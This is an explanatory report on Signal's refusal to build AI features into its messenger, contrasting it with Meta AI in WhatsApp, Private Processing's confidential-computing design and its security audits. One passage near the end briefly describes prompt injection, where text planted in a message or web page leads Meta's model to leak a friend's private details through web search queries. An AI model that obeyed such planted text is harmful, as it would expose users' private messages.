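# Signal's refusal to build AI features into its messenger

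## Signal's design, its funding and its president's view of AI, up to 2024

Signal is a free messaging app for phones and computers. A US nonprofit, the Signal Technology Foundation, owns the company that develops it. The app carries text messages, files, and voice and video calls, and encrypts them so that Signal itself cannot read or hear them. Meta's WhatsApp, a far larger messenger, encrypts messages in much the same way but has a built-in AI assistant called Meta AI. An AI assistant is a program built on a generative model that answers questions or writes, summarises or translates text on request. Signal has refused to add one, and its president, Meredith Whittaker, has said repeatedly that the app will not add generative AI assistants or other AI features that need users' data. In June 2025 Signal promised "no AI clutter", and in November 2026 it began blocking the AI assistants of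 phone operating systems. Much of the reasoning behind its refusal predates these assistants and starts from how the app handles a message.

### One message, from sender to receiver

When Alice writes to Bob on Signal, her phone encrypts the message before sending it, using a key that only her phone and Bob's can compute. Signal's servers hold the encrypted message until Bob's phone comes online, collects it and decrypts it. The servers can then delete their copy. Signal also deletes messages that nobody collects, according to Whittaker and Lund (2023) in *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive*, a post about the app's workings and costs. This system is called end-to-end encryption, and it lets only the devices of the people in a conversation read the messages, not the company that carries them. Those devices, where the app decrypts and shows messages, are called the endpoints.

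Signal's encryption keys change as Alice and Bob exchange messages. Their phones attach small blocks of data to the messages, from which both phones can compute a new secret without sending the secret itself. They then mix this secret into the old keys to make new ones. Engineers call the process a ratchet because it runs only forwards. A thief who copies the current keys from Alice's phone cannot compute the keys to messages sent before the last turn of the ratchet, and the stolen keys stop working for new messages after the next turn. Signal explained the mechanism in October 2025, when it added another ratchet to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Anyone can use the basic protocol, and WhatsApp does.

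All of this protects the message in transit. Bob's device must decrypt it for him to read, and from then on its safety depends on him and his device. He can forward it. Despite the ratchet, anyone who unlocks his phone can read whatever history it still holds. Other software may also be able to copy the screen. For example, Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature announced in May 2024, takes screenshots every few seconds and stores them in a searchable database. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user by reading from and acting in several apps, raise the same problem.

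Encrypting a message's content also does not by itself hide its metadata, the other information about the message, such as who sent it to whom and when. A carrier that cannot read Alice's messages may still see that she writes to a particular doctor every night. Signal has put considerable work into hiding metadata from itself. Whittaker and Lund write that it does not know who is sending a user messages and cannot see anyone's address book or profile. But any server sees the internet address of a device that connects to it, so the operator can only choose whether to record that address.

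It can take considerable effort to show new users which friends already have the app without exposing their address books. The easy way to find these friends is to upload every contact to the company. Since 2017 Signal has instead used confidential computing, which processes data on a server inside hardware-isolated memory that the server's operator is meant to be unable to read. Whittaker and Lund report that at its peak the search took nearly 600 servers and more than $2 million a year, before better algorithms and newer hardware cut the number of servers to about ten. So Signal does not object to the technique as such. WhatsApp later chose it for running AI features on message content, and the dispute over that choice is partly about how far the hardware can be trusted.

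### What Signal can hand over

Data minimisation means designing a service so that its operator never holds data it does not need. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, stated the principle in *Looking back at how Signal works, as the world moves forward* (moxie0, 2020), which defines privacy as "keeping your data out of anyone else's hands – including our own", rather than as a company "responsibly" managing the data under its control. On this view, even a company with good intentions is wrong to keep a large database, because thieves can break into it, courts can order the company to open it, and the company may one day want to make money from it.

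Signal's design had a practical test in the first half of 2016, when federal prosecutors in Virginia served a grand jury subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, on Open Whisper Systems, the group that then developed Signal. For two phone numbers, they requested names, addresses, email addresses, payment methods, logs of internet addresses, call records and associated accounts, "from inception to the present". The papers are in *Open Whisper Documents* (2016), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Open Whisper Systems. One of the numbers had no account. For the other, the lawyers supplied the account's creation time and the date it last connected. They also objected that the law does not let prosecutors obtain some of the listed items by subpoena, though Open Whisper Systems had none of those items to hand over.

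If the prosecutors had sent the same demand to a service that stores contacts, profiles and groups, they could have obtained the suspect's name and photograph, a list of acquaintances and the membership of every group. That is enough to learn a great deal about someone's life without reading any messages. WhatsApp protects the content of messages with Signal's own protocol but keeps more data about its users. When Signal published a similar subpoena in 2021, the Daily Dot noted that WhatsApp could give the police a user's name, internet address, email address, profile photos and address book.

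Investigators seem to have slowly learned to ask Signal only for data it keeps. A subpoena that Signal published in October 2021 still asked for correspondence, contacts, groups and calls, and Signal answered with two timestamps per account (Signal, 2021). But in a case made public in March 2026, a grand jury in the District of Columbia requested only the creation and last-connection times for 37 numbers (Signal, 2026). Seven of the numbers had no account, Signal had nothing for the period in question on another 24, and it supplied data for six. In November 2026 it disclosed another subpoena from the same court, the latest entry in Signal's *Government Requests*.

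These cases are better evidence than a privacy policy because Signal answered under legal compulsion, but they have limits. Prosecutors identify an account by its phone number, so they learn something about the person who has that number even when Signal replies that no account exists. Signal's answers were short because it has no key to read messages and has chosen not to keep a log of connections. A different management could choose to keep one.

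### Who pays for it

It therefore matters who the management answers to. Signal's parent is a charity under US tax law and has no shareholders. Whittaker and Lund call this a structural safeguard because no investor can press the organisation to "sacrifice a little privacy" for growth. The starting money came from Brian Acton, who co-founded WhatsApp in 2009 and, after its sale to Facebook (now Meta), left over the use of customer data and targeted advertising. According to the Signal Technology Foundation, he put in $50 million of his own money in February 2018 to start the foundation with Marlinspike.

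In November 2023, Whittaker and Lund put Signal's infrastructure costs at about $14 million a year. The largest item, at $6 million, was registration, meaning the text messages and voice calls that deliver sign-up codes to new users. Servers took $2.9 million, bandwidth $2.8 million and temporary storage $1.3 million. Some of the cost comes from protecting privacy. For example, Signal sends calls from strangers through a relay so that the caller cannot learn the other person's internet address, which uses far more bandwidth than connecting the two phones directly. Signal spent another $19 million on around 50 staff. They expected it to need about $50 million a year by 2025.

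The tax filings show a gap and slower growth than that. The figures up to 2023 come from ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation* page. Those for 2024, the latest year, come from Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' filings.

| Year | Contributions ($m) | Total revenue ($m) | Expenses ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| 2019 | 17.6 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| 2020 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
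| 2021 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 33.1 |
| 2022 | 23.4 | 26.1 | 30.5 |
| 2023 | 22.7 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| 2024 | 21.8 | 29.4 | 38.0 |

Donations more than doubled in 2022 and have fallen slightly since, while expenses have kept rising. In 2024 Signal also earned $6.4 million in licensing fees, but it still ran an $8.6 million deficit and ended the year with debts larger than its assets.

Most of the debt is a loan of $33.8 million, which the 2024 filing lists as owed to officers or directors. The lender is presumably Acton, since Whittaker and Lund thank him for an initial loan. The sum grew over the year by exactly the interest charged, $876,064, which suggests that Signal repaid nothing and borrowed nothing new. Acton is also the foundation's sole legal member, which means that he alone elects its directors and that he can remove them. Whittaker and Lund want many small donors so that Signal has no "single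 point of funding failure", but on these figures it is still some way from that. The nonprofit form keeps out investors who might want to earn money from chats, but it leaves Signal heavily dependent on Acton, whose record on that question is good.

Signal has begun to charge for extras. In September 2025 it introduced its first paid feature, a $1.99 monthly plan for backing up media older than 45 days, and it stores the backups without a direct link to the payment or the user's account. *Signal Will Let You Sign Up Without a Phone Number* (Rudra, 2026) reports that a year later it was testing sign-up without a phone number for $3. An AI assistant on its servers would be a new expense for an organisation already in deficit. Signal therefore has a financial reason to go without one as well as a principled one, so the refusal alone is weak evidence of how much it would give up for the principle.

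### Whittaker's argument about AI

Whittaker was known as a critic of the AI industry before she became Signal's president in 2022. She worked at Google for more than a decade, helped to organise the staff walkout of 2018, co-founded the AI Now Institute (a policy research group in New York), and advised the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission on AI. She sits on Signal's five-member board with Amba Kak, the institute's current director, and Jay Sullivan, who once led the development of an AI assistant at Facebook.

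She argued against surveillance from the start of her presidency. In November 2022 she told the news agency AFP that people were turning to Signal because they saw the danger of leaving their thoughts, locations and friendships with "corporate and state surveillance actors" (*Surveillance ‘existential’ danger of tech, says Signal boss*, The Star). By June 2023 she was applying the same argument to AI. HOLO's *Venn Diagram of AI Concerns and Privacy Concerns a Circle* (2023) reports that she told a Bloomberg conference, "AI is a surveillance technology," and said that a diagram of AI concerns and privacy concerns would be a single circle. She repeated the claim at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that year, as Maruccia reports in *AI is a surveillance technology, says Signal boss*.

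Put together from these interviews and one with Slate, which Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, quotes at length, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What companies sell as AI is a set of statistical systems that make predictions from large amounts of data.
2. The companies in question gathered that data through surveillance, or some variant of the surveillance business.
3. Organisations then use the systems to make decisions about people, most of whom never chose to deal with an AI and may not know that they have.
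4. Therefore AI is a surveillance technology.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it concerns data in general, and the conclusion follows only if the data is about people. Not every AI system depends on collected personal data. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Google DeepMind program, learned to play Go from games against itself, and the company's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from public scientific databases. Even the language models behind today's assistants fit the second premise rather badly, since much of their early training text came from the public web. The people who wrote that text may object to its use, but their complaint differs from that of someone whom an advertiser has tracked from site to site.

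A weaker version of Whittaker's position still holds. The advertising business paid for many of the data centres and researchers that made modern AI possible, and it gives its owners a standing reason to collect more data. That claim concerns the industry's origins and incentives, and does not establish what any particular system does with anyone's data. The third premise is similarly limited. It fits face recognition in the street or a hidden credit score quite well, but hardly applies to a translation button that a user presses on purpose.

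Signal can refuse to build an assistant on grounds of data minimisation alone, even if Whittaker is wrong about the history of AI. A program that summarises a chat needs the text of the chat. Signal's servers hold no readable text, so an assistant running there would require the app to send them readable messages, which the encryption exists to prevent. This argument does not rule out on-device processing, where the model runs on the user's own phone or computer and the data need not go to a server. Signal itself has used on-device processing since June 2020, when its image editor gained a tool that uses machine learning on the phone to find faces in a photo and blurs them before the user sends it.

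## Meta AI enters WhatsApp and Signal promises "no AI clutter", 2023 to 2025

Meta brought its assistant to WhatsApp in stages. In September 2023, some users could start generating stickers and images in their chats and asking dozens of AI characters questions, according to WhatsApp's *Let's explore AI* (2023). SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights group, reports that the rollout began in the United States. Meta AI then came gradually to India in 2024, and to the European Union, Britain and Australia in spring 2025.

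The 2025 expansion drew complaints, mostly about a new button, a blue circle in the corner of the main chat screen. The search bar's prompt also changed to "Ask Meta AI or Search". Users could not remove either one. BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off* describes frustrated posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. WhatsApp replied that the feature was "entirely optional" and compared it to other permanent parts of the app. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, advised that people could mute their chats with Meta AI but not turn it off, and that they now had to use the Meta AI search bar even to search their own old messages.

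So WhatsApp users have the assistant whether or not they use it. That may matter in competition law. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* cites an earlier decision on Facebook Marketplace, in which the European Commission wrote that a company can coerce customers into taking a second product even if they need not use it. The objection is that Meta uses WhatsApp's reach to favour its own assistant. Meta could meet it by offering rival assistants alongside its own, but that would not make anyone's chats more private.

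### What Meta receives

End-to-end encryption keeps Meta from reading what people write to each other on WhatsApp. If a user asks Meta AI about a rash in a separate chat, however, the question has to reach Meta in readable form, because the model runs on Meta's servers. Kris Shrishak, an adviser on AI and privacy, told the BBC that in such a chat "one of the ends is Meta, not your friend".

In the group, Bob can call the assistant by typing @Meta AI and a question. According to *Privacy Matters*, a post by a product director at Meta (Clark, 2023), the assistant reads a group message only when it contains @Meta AI or when someone replies to it with @Meta AI. So if Carol mentions her divorce and Bob replies to her message by asking Meta AI what she is entitled to, Meta receives both messages. The rest of the conversation stays end-to-end encrypted.

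Meta's later statements are vaguer. In its current answers to privacy questions, WhatsApp says that Meta receives "what you or others send it". DroidApp's *WhatsApp chain message about Meta AI is incorrect* (2026) reports that Meta spoke of "relevant messages" without specifying how much of a chat that covers. Clark's rule, on a page that Meta last amended in November 2025, is therefore the most exact available. The tag may no longer work everywhere. According to The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026), some users reported in September 2026 that @Meta AI no longer answered in their groups, and WhatsApp had not confirmed any change.

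Summaries of unread messages, by contrast, need the text of the chat itself. WhatsApp generates them using Private Processing, a confidential computing system meant to keep Meta from reading that text.

### What Meta may do with it

Meta has wide freedom to use ordinary exchanges with the assistant once it receives them. Clark writes that Meta may keep what people share and use it to personalise answers, that staff and software review conversations, and that Meta may pass some questions to partners such as search companies. Users can delete what they have told the assistant by typing a reset command.

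Meta may also train its models on these exchanges. In April 2025 Shrishak suggested to the BBC that Meta, facing lawsuits over the data it had already used, might want the WhatsApp feature as a new source. Clark had written that Meta did not train on private messages with friends and family, but in November 2025 Meta amended the post to make an exception for messages that "you or someone in the chat" chooses to share with the AI. The amendment confirms that Meta can use such messages for training, as Shrishak expected, though it does not prove that this was Meta's motive for adding the feature.

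Meta (2025) then announced that from 16 December 2025, in most regions, it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and ads they see. Someone who chats about hiking might then see ads for boots. Meta excludes some subjects from ad targeting, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Alice's question about her rash should therefore not bring her ads for skin cream, but Meta may still keep the question and train on it, because the exclusion covers only ads.

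Help Net Security's *Meta AI in WhatsApp organizes chats and reopens privacy issues* warns that anyone who uses Meta AI, on WhatsApp or elsewhere, has no way to opt out of this. That is slightly too broad, because Meta says it will not use WhatsApp conversations with the assistant to personalise a person's other accounts unless that person has joined them in Accounts Center, an optional tool for linking WhatsApp to Facebook and Instagram. But this commitment covers only use across accounts, so it does not exclude using the conversations to influence ads inside WhatsApp. WhatsApp's examples of the information it uses for those ads are location, language, channels followed and reactions to earlier ads. They do not include AI chats, but WhatsApp does not present the list as complete.

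Naidu (2025) read Meta's revised privacy policy for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, and reported in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Meta also records what other people tell its AI about a user, including messages the user sent them. That user has less control over the record than the person talking to the AI. The purposes listed in the policy include sharing information with law enforcement. Data minimisation is meant to prevent records like these stored conversations from being created.

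In May 2026 Meta gave the assistant an incognito mode, which runs on Private Processing and does not save the conversation, according to DeleteMe, a company that sells data-removal services. Users have to choose this mode.

### The false rumour and Advanced Chat Privacy

Meta AI does not read private chats in general, but by July 2025 a warning was spreading on Facebook, X and WhatsApp that AI could read every group chat unless members switched on a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, corrected this that September in *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* (2025). EFF explained that what people say to Meta AI is not end-to-end encrypted, but everything else in the chat is, whether the setting is on or off. Versions of the rumour persisted, and *Non Meta IA ne va pas se mettre à lire vos messages* (Carballeda,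 2026) was still debunking it for French readers in October 2026.

WhatsApp had introduced the setting in April 2025, soon after the blue circle reached Europe. It stops people in a chat from exporting the conversation, stops their phones from saving media automatically, and blocks some AI features. These include the @Meta AI tag and summaries, according to Africa Check's *That viral WhatsApp warning is wrong*. The setting therefore restricts the other people in the chat rather than Meta. It is off by default, and people must turn it on separately for each chat. Anyone in the chat can turn it off again, which leaves a notice for the others. A group's administrator can prevent other members from changing the setting, but in a conversation between two people neither can lock it, EFF notes.

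Bob can copy Carol's message and paste it into a chatbot whether they use WhatsApp or Signal, and neither app can prevent this. WhatsApp makes sharing easier because Meta AI is available inside the conversation by default, so Bob can give it Carol's message with a single tag.

A WhatsApp spokesperson told Africa Check that users "have to take action to start the conversation" with Meta's AI, and that it otherwise receives nothing from them. This is a sound defence against the rumour but a weaker one for group chats, because the person who tags the AI may be sharing text that someone else wrote.

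The company has kept the same position while adding more AI. In November 2026 a test version of the Android app began showing separate conversations with Meta AI in the chat list, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026). The same month, WhatsApp's chief executive, Kunal Shah, said WhatsApp would use AI to improve efficiency while personal messages and calls stayed end-to-end encrypted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp To Use AI To Save Time, Privacy Unchanged* (2026).

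### Advertisements, and Whittaker's answer

On 16 June 2025, about two months after the row over the button, WhatsApp announced advertising. Meta's *Helping You Find More Channels and Businesses on WhatsApp* (2025) limits it to the Updates tab, which is separate from people's chats. The tab holds Status, where users post photos and videos that vanish after a day, and Channels, which are public broadcasts. Businesses could now buy ads in Status, and channel owners could pay to promote their channels. Meta said it would choose ads based on users' country or city, their language, the channels they followed and their earlier reactions to ads. For people who had linked their accounts, it would also use information from Facebook and Instagram. It said it would not use personal messages, calls or group memberships.

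The announcement was awkward because in 2023 WhatsApp's chief had firmly denied a report that the app was exploring advertising (SpaceDaily, *WhatsApp introduces first major advertising features*, 2025). The Austrian privacy group noyb argued that linking data for personalised ads without freely given consent was illegal in the EU. WhatsApp told TechRadar that noyb's statement was inaccurate (*WhatsApp ads are here*, 2025). Bill Budington, a technologist at EFF, told SMEX that WhatsApp was not compromising its encryption and that the change was "a matter of degrees", but he thought it unnecessary and expected it to expose people to more tracking.

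Whittaker responded by inviting people to use Signal, which she promised would have "no AI clutter, and no surveillance ads, whatever the rest of the industry does". Tangermann's *Mansplaining Audacity* quotes the promise from Bluesky. VOI's *WhatsApp Insinuation, Signal Application Promises The Future Of Advertising Platforms* reports it as a post on X, with attached news headlines about WhatsApp's use of data for advertising.

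### What the promise covers

"Clutter" is a complaint about what is on the screen, so the promise certainly covers a button like WhatsApp's blue circle. It does not obviously cover a model that filters spam in the background, even one that has to read messages to do it. Signal's image editor already has a machine-learning tool that blurs faces, which the promise presumably was not meant to condemn. It is unclear whether Signal could add a translator that runs on the phone and stays hidden until the user turns it on without breaking the promise.

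The post is therefore looser than Whittaker's other statements, which rule out AI features that need users' data. It also adds a commitment about taste, since an assistant that ran entirely on the phone would satisfy data minimisation but could still be clutter. Whittaker seems to object on both grounds. Fortune (2025) reports that she considers the AI features in rival messengers unnecessary and unwanted, apart from the danger she sees in AI agents.

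"Surveillance ads" is also narrower than it sounds. It naturally means ads chosen with data about the person who sees them, so Signal could show every user the same banner and arguably still keep its word. VOI nevertheless understood her to be promising no ads at all, and many readers probably did too.

WhatsApp's history shows why such wording matters. Acton and his co-founder, Jan Koum, charged $1 a year so they would not need advertisers, and Koum kept a note from Acton on his desk that began "No Ads!". When they sold the company to Facebook in 2014, they promised "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *WhatsApp introduces ads, fulfilling a plan its cofounders hated*. In 2025 Meta defended the ads in the Updates tab by saying that they do not interrupt personal chats. Meta can therefore claim to have kept the promise as worded. But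 Acton had already told Forbes in 2018 that the plan for ads in Status broke a social compact with users.

### What holds Signal to it

Whittaker's post is a public promise by one executive, and a successor could drop it. Signal's charitable status does not forbid advertising either, since many nonprofit magazines carry ads. But other circumstances would make the promise harder to break. Signal has no shareholders, and Acton, who controls its board, left Facebook over advertising, although that safeguard lasts only as long as he keeps his control and his opinions. Signal also publishes its app's code, so if the app began to send readable text to an assistant on a server, outside programmers could find the change, though they could not prevent it.

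The clause about the rest of the industry means Signal can't later justify adding an assistant by saying that every competitor has one and users now expect it. The clause doesn't cover financial pressure, the other likely reason to add one.

Whittaker had an obvious reason to mention AI when replying to news about ads, since WhatsApp users were complaining about both and she wanted them to switch. But the pairing also follows from her view that AI grew out of the surveillance business. Advertising and cloud-based assistants both give a messaging company a use for text it would otherwise have no reason to read. In June 2025 this was still mostly an argument about incentives, but four months later Meta announced that it would use conversations with its AI to help choose its ads. Not every assistant has to serve advertisers, though. A subscription could pay for one, and Meta's incognito mode,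 if it works as described, keeps the conversation from Meta altogether.

VOI reports that many people who replied to the post on X doubted the promise, while others welcomed it. On Bluesky, one man told Whittaker that Signal would soon integrate a large language model and that its engineers had already begun the groundwork. She denied it. He insisted that he had better insight, and other users mocked him at length for explaining Signal's plans to its president.

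Tangermann mentions no evidence of the groundwork, and Signal added no assistant in the following eighteen months. But the man also asked how a nonprofit's developers are supposed to earn a living, and his question deserved a better reception. A free assistant would increase Signal's deficit, but a paid one might not, and Signal was charging for backups within three months of the promise.

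## The dispute over whether a messenger's AI can be private, 2025 and 2026

Signal's refusal on grounds of data minimisation is based on the assumption that whoever runs a model can read what goes into it. Meta disputed this in April 2025, when it announced Private Processing. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes servers that could summarise messages or suggest replies without giving Meta access to the text. If the design works, a messenger can offer an assistant without having access to its users' conversations, and Signal would need a reason other than data minimisation to go without one.

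### A summary of unread messages

Suppose Bob returns to a WhatsApp group with eighty unread messages and asks for a summary. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a technical paper that the company last revised in October 2026, sets out what happens next. In simplified form:

1. Bob's phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a real WhatsApp user without showing which one.
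2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that Fastly, an internet infrastructure company, operates. Fastly sees Bob's internet address but not his request. Meta picks a server without knowing who is asking, so an insider cannot easily steer Bob to a machine they have tampered with.
3. The phone checks the server's software. The server's AMD processor has computed a fingerprint of that software and signed it with a key unique to the chip. The phone verifies the signature, and also checks that Cloudflare, another infrastructure company, has recorded the software in a log open to outsiders.
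4. If the checks succeed, the phone sends the messages, encrypted with a key that only the phone and the server's isolated memory hold.
5. A model writes the summary, and the server returns it in encrypted form.

The third step, which engineers call attestation, is meant to assure Bob that the server runs software that outside researchers can examine, and that this software has no way to pass his messages on. The rest of the design depends on this step, because encryption alone would only assure him that his messages reached one particular server.

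The phone sends only the messages that Bob wants summarised. According to Meta, the server never writes them to disk, and it discards the model's working memory after each request. Some technical data leaves the isolated memory, such as approved error logs and processor usage figures. Bob can turn on a report, off by default, that records what his phone sent and which servers handled it.

Bob must still trust several companies. The right-hand column below follows from the roles that Meta describes.

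| Company | Its part in the summary | What it could do if dishonest or hacked |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Makes the processor and certifies its key | Certify a machine that does not isolate its memory |
| Nvidia | Makes the chip that runs the model | Approve chip software that leaks data |
| Cloudflare | Logs each version of the software | Help Meta hide a version from researchers |
| Fastly | Relays the request and distributes keys | Help Meta connect the request to Bob |
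| Meta | Writes the app and the server software, and runs the data centre | Weaken the app's checks or tamper with the machines |

Meta excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers from the threats it defends against. It also acknowledges physical weaknesses, including that the Nvidia chip does not encrypt its own memory and that the connections between chips are unencrypted when a model needs several of them. Meta relies partly on guarding its data centres to prevent such attacks, which helps against intruders but not against Meta itself, the company the system is supposed to keep out.

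Researchers can examine the programs but not the models or the system prompts, which are standing instructions for how a model should behave. The log lets them see that Meta has changed a prompt, but not the new wording. A summary goes only to Bob's phone, so a bad prompt could mislead him but could not by itself send Carol's messages to Meta.

### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security firms to look for flaws. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the summary service, according to its *Public Report* (2025). Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, eight of high severity and 12 informational. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 findings in the two reports.

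Some of these flaws defeated attestation itself. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the server loaded certain settings after the processor had taken its fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to load extra code that copied every message, and Bob's phone would still have accepted the server as genuine. In another case, the server's proof did not show when it had been made. An attacker who broke into one server once could have taken its proof and keys and used them to run a fake server indefinitely.

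Meta fixed both problems. Each proof now includes a random number from the user's phone, so an old proof no longer works. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and chose to leave eight minor ones.

Trail of Bits concluded that confidential computing can support private AI features if developers are rigorous about the details, and that the flaws lay in Meta's implementation rather than in the idea itself. NCC Group reached a similar verdict, finding strong privacy protection along with critical dependencies, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*.

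These audits are good evidence that Private Processing is a serious attempt at privacy. Meta paid for them, but it also let the firms publish embarrassing results. The audits are weaker evidence about the system today. NCC Group (2025) warned that the code was still changing and that the launch version might differ from the one it reviewed. Meta replaces the base software about once a week, so there have presumably been dozens of replacements since then. The log makes continued checking possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it.

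Nor has the work settled the argument among privacy advocates. At EFF, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, still saw a conflict in September 2026. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the isolated hardware that confidential computing uses.)

### Keeping the model on the phone

On-device processing avoids most of these problems. If Bob's phone writes the summary, the messages stay on his phone, and he does not have to trust a relay, a log or a data centre.

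In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) examined whether AI features are compatible with encrypted messaging, both technically and under US and EU law. They recommend processing messages on users' own devices where possible. If messages are processed elsewhere, they argue, no third party should be able to see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the system should use each user's content only to fulfil that user's requests.

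Summaries are probably among the easier AI features to move onto newer phones. The usual objection is that phones are too weak, and Meta presents Private Processing as a system for tasks that phones cannot handle well enough. But Quartz (2026) reports that the early features, including summaries, ran on relatively compact models, and that Meta used a larger one for its incognito chats. A model that is compact for a data centre may still be too large for a cheap phone.

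Signal's published answer on local models is a brief footnote in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025). It warns that a local model with the right permissions could scan a user's files and build a detailed profile for targeted advertising. Running locally does not make a program safe, because it may still send its results elsewhere.

The warning is correct for an assistant in the operating system that can read every app, because the danger comes from those permissions. A translator inside Signal could work on one message at a time, with no access to other files and no way to send anything out. Outside programmers could check those limits in Signal's published code. The footnote is therefore no reason for Signal to reject such a tool, although Whittaker might still consider it clutter.

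### How far the academics agree with Signal

Knodel and colleagues support Signal more clearly on training. They conclude that using encrypted messages to train a model that other people will use is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. Part of the reason is that confidentiality in cryptography strictly means that an outsider learns nothing about a message, including derived facts such as whether it contains a particular word. A shared model trained on someone's messages could reveal such facts to strangers.

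Knodel and colleagues' rules give Signal less support on summaries. Meta's Private Processing uses a person's request only to answer that person, and it is meant to keep everyone else from seeing the text. If the hardware works as intended, the design appears to meet their conditions for processing on a server. This report is applying their rules here, since they completed the current version of their paper in March 2025, a month before Meta announced the system.

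Their rules on consent are harder for WhatsApp to meet. They want assistants off by default and list group consent among the questions a provider must consider. Bob requests the summary, but Carol wrote some of the messages, and no one asks her. She can block summaries with Advanced Chat Privacy, if she knows the setting exists. She may reasonably not care whether a machine condenses her messages for Bob, who could read them anyway. But she has more at stake if the hardware fails, because his choice would then have exposed her words.

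### Confer, a private chatbot from Signal's founder

Marlinspike has instead built his own AI service, Confer, a separate chatbot that competes with products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* explains that Confer is open source and encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device creates and stores. People with enough technical knowledge can also check the code that Confer runs, so it offers the same general kind of check as Private Processing.

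Marlinspike objects that ordinary chatbots feel like a private conversation with a friend while the company keeps the chats for training and analysis. In a November 2026 interview, he said that only users, and not he himself, could read their chats on Confer (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). He added that the large AI companies do not run private services but could build them.

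Confer is awkward for Whittaker's broader claim that AI is a surveillance technology, because Signal's founder evidently thinks that the surveillance comes from how companies run their assistants and that a different design can avoid it. It is less awkward for Signal's refusal to build AI into its messenger. Users have to open a separate app and decide what to type there, so no group chat includes an assistant by default. Someone could consistently support Confer and still want Signal to stay as it is.

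Private Processing resembles Confer closely enough to raise the question of whether Meta uses Marlinspike's technology. In its October 2026 account of the system, Meta credits parts from AMD, Nvidia, Cloudflare and Fastly, as well as open-source software that includes a component of Google's Oak project, but it does not credit Confer. Meta had also announced its design by April 2025, and auditors were already working on it in January 2025. Meta's account therefore gives no sign that WhatsApp's summaries depend on Confer, though this does not rule out cooperation on other Meta products.

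### Who controls the guarantee

Signal gave its main answer on confidential computing in November 2026, when Whittaker (2026) wrote in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that the technology was "not a complete solution" and let providers decide how much privacy to guarantee, if any. She was discussing the assistants that Apple and Google build into phones, but the point also applies to WhatsApp.

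Attestation shows which software a server is running, but it does not stop Meta from changing that software later. Meta also writes the app that performs the check, including the list of keys and software versions the app accepts. Meta could therefore publish a new version that let the assistant remember conversations, and every check could still succeed. The log would make the change harder to hide, but users could refuse it only by giving up the feature.

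A version of this objection applies to Signal too, since it controls its own app and could release a version that protects users less. Signal also relies on confidential computing to match users' address books. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) cites this as evidence that the technology can serve privacy. Signal can answer that contact matching puts much less at risk than AI summaries do. If the hardware fails during a contact search, an attacker may learn whose numbers a user has, whereas a failure during a summary exposes what the user's friends wrote. This is a good reason for Signal to be more cautious about messages, but the difference is one of degree, and Whittaker's objection does not show that the technology is worthless.

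Her point is stronger when an assistant can do more than return text to the user. When someone asks Meta AI about recent news in a private chat, the model may need to search the web. Meta says the model then writes a query based on the request and the relevant conversation, and the query leaves the protected system in readable form. It goes to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity, limits the model to five queries of 100 characters per request, and lets users see the queries or turn searching off.

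These are sensible limits, but five hundred characters can easily hold a friend's name and diagnosis. Whether a query includes them depends on the model and on its prompt, which Meta keeps private. The information could therefore leak even if the hardware worked perfectly. An outsider might even cause a leak deliberately through prompt injection, by putting text in a message or on a web page that the model treats as an instruction. Meta gives this risk as one reason for limiting the number of queries.

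A summary needs no web search, so the problem does not arise there, but it may with Side Chat, which Meta announced in May 2026. Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* quotes Meta describing Side Chat as private help with any chat, using the context of the discussion. If Side Chat can also search the web, the privacy of Carol's messages will depend partly on what the model looks up. This is the most persuasive case for Signal's caution, because useful assistants tend to need outside information and the hardware protects only the data that stays inside it.

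### Whether users want it

Whittaker also argues that the features are not worth even a small risk. "No one wants AI in their messaging app," she told Nolan (2025) in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, dismissing the benefits as "yawn-inducing conveniences". Nolan described consumer demand as mixed, with some interest in translation and summaries.

Whittaker's claim is almost certainly false if taken literally, but it is more plausible as a claim about what most people would miss. Even someone who resented WhatsApp's blue circle may want a relative's messages translated. Knodel and colleagues cite research and reporting that consumers can be much more sceptical of AI products than the companies adding them are. That research and reporting concerns AI products in general, so it is weak evidence about any one feature in a messenger.

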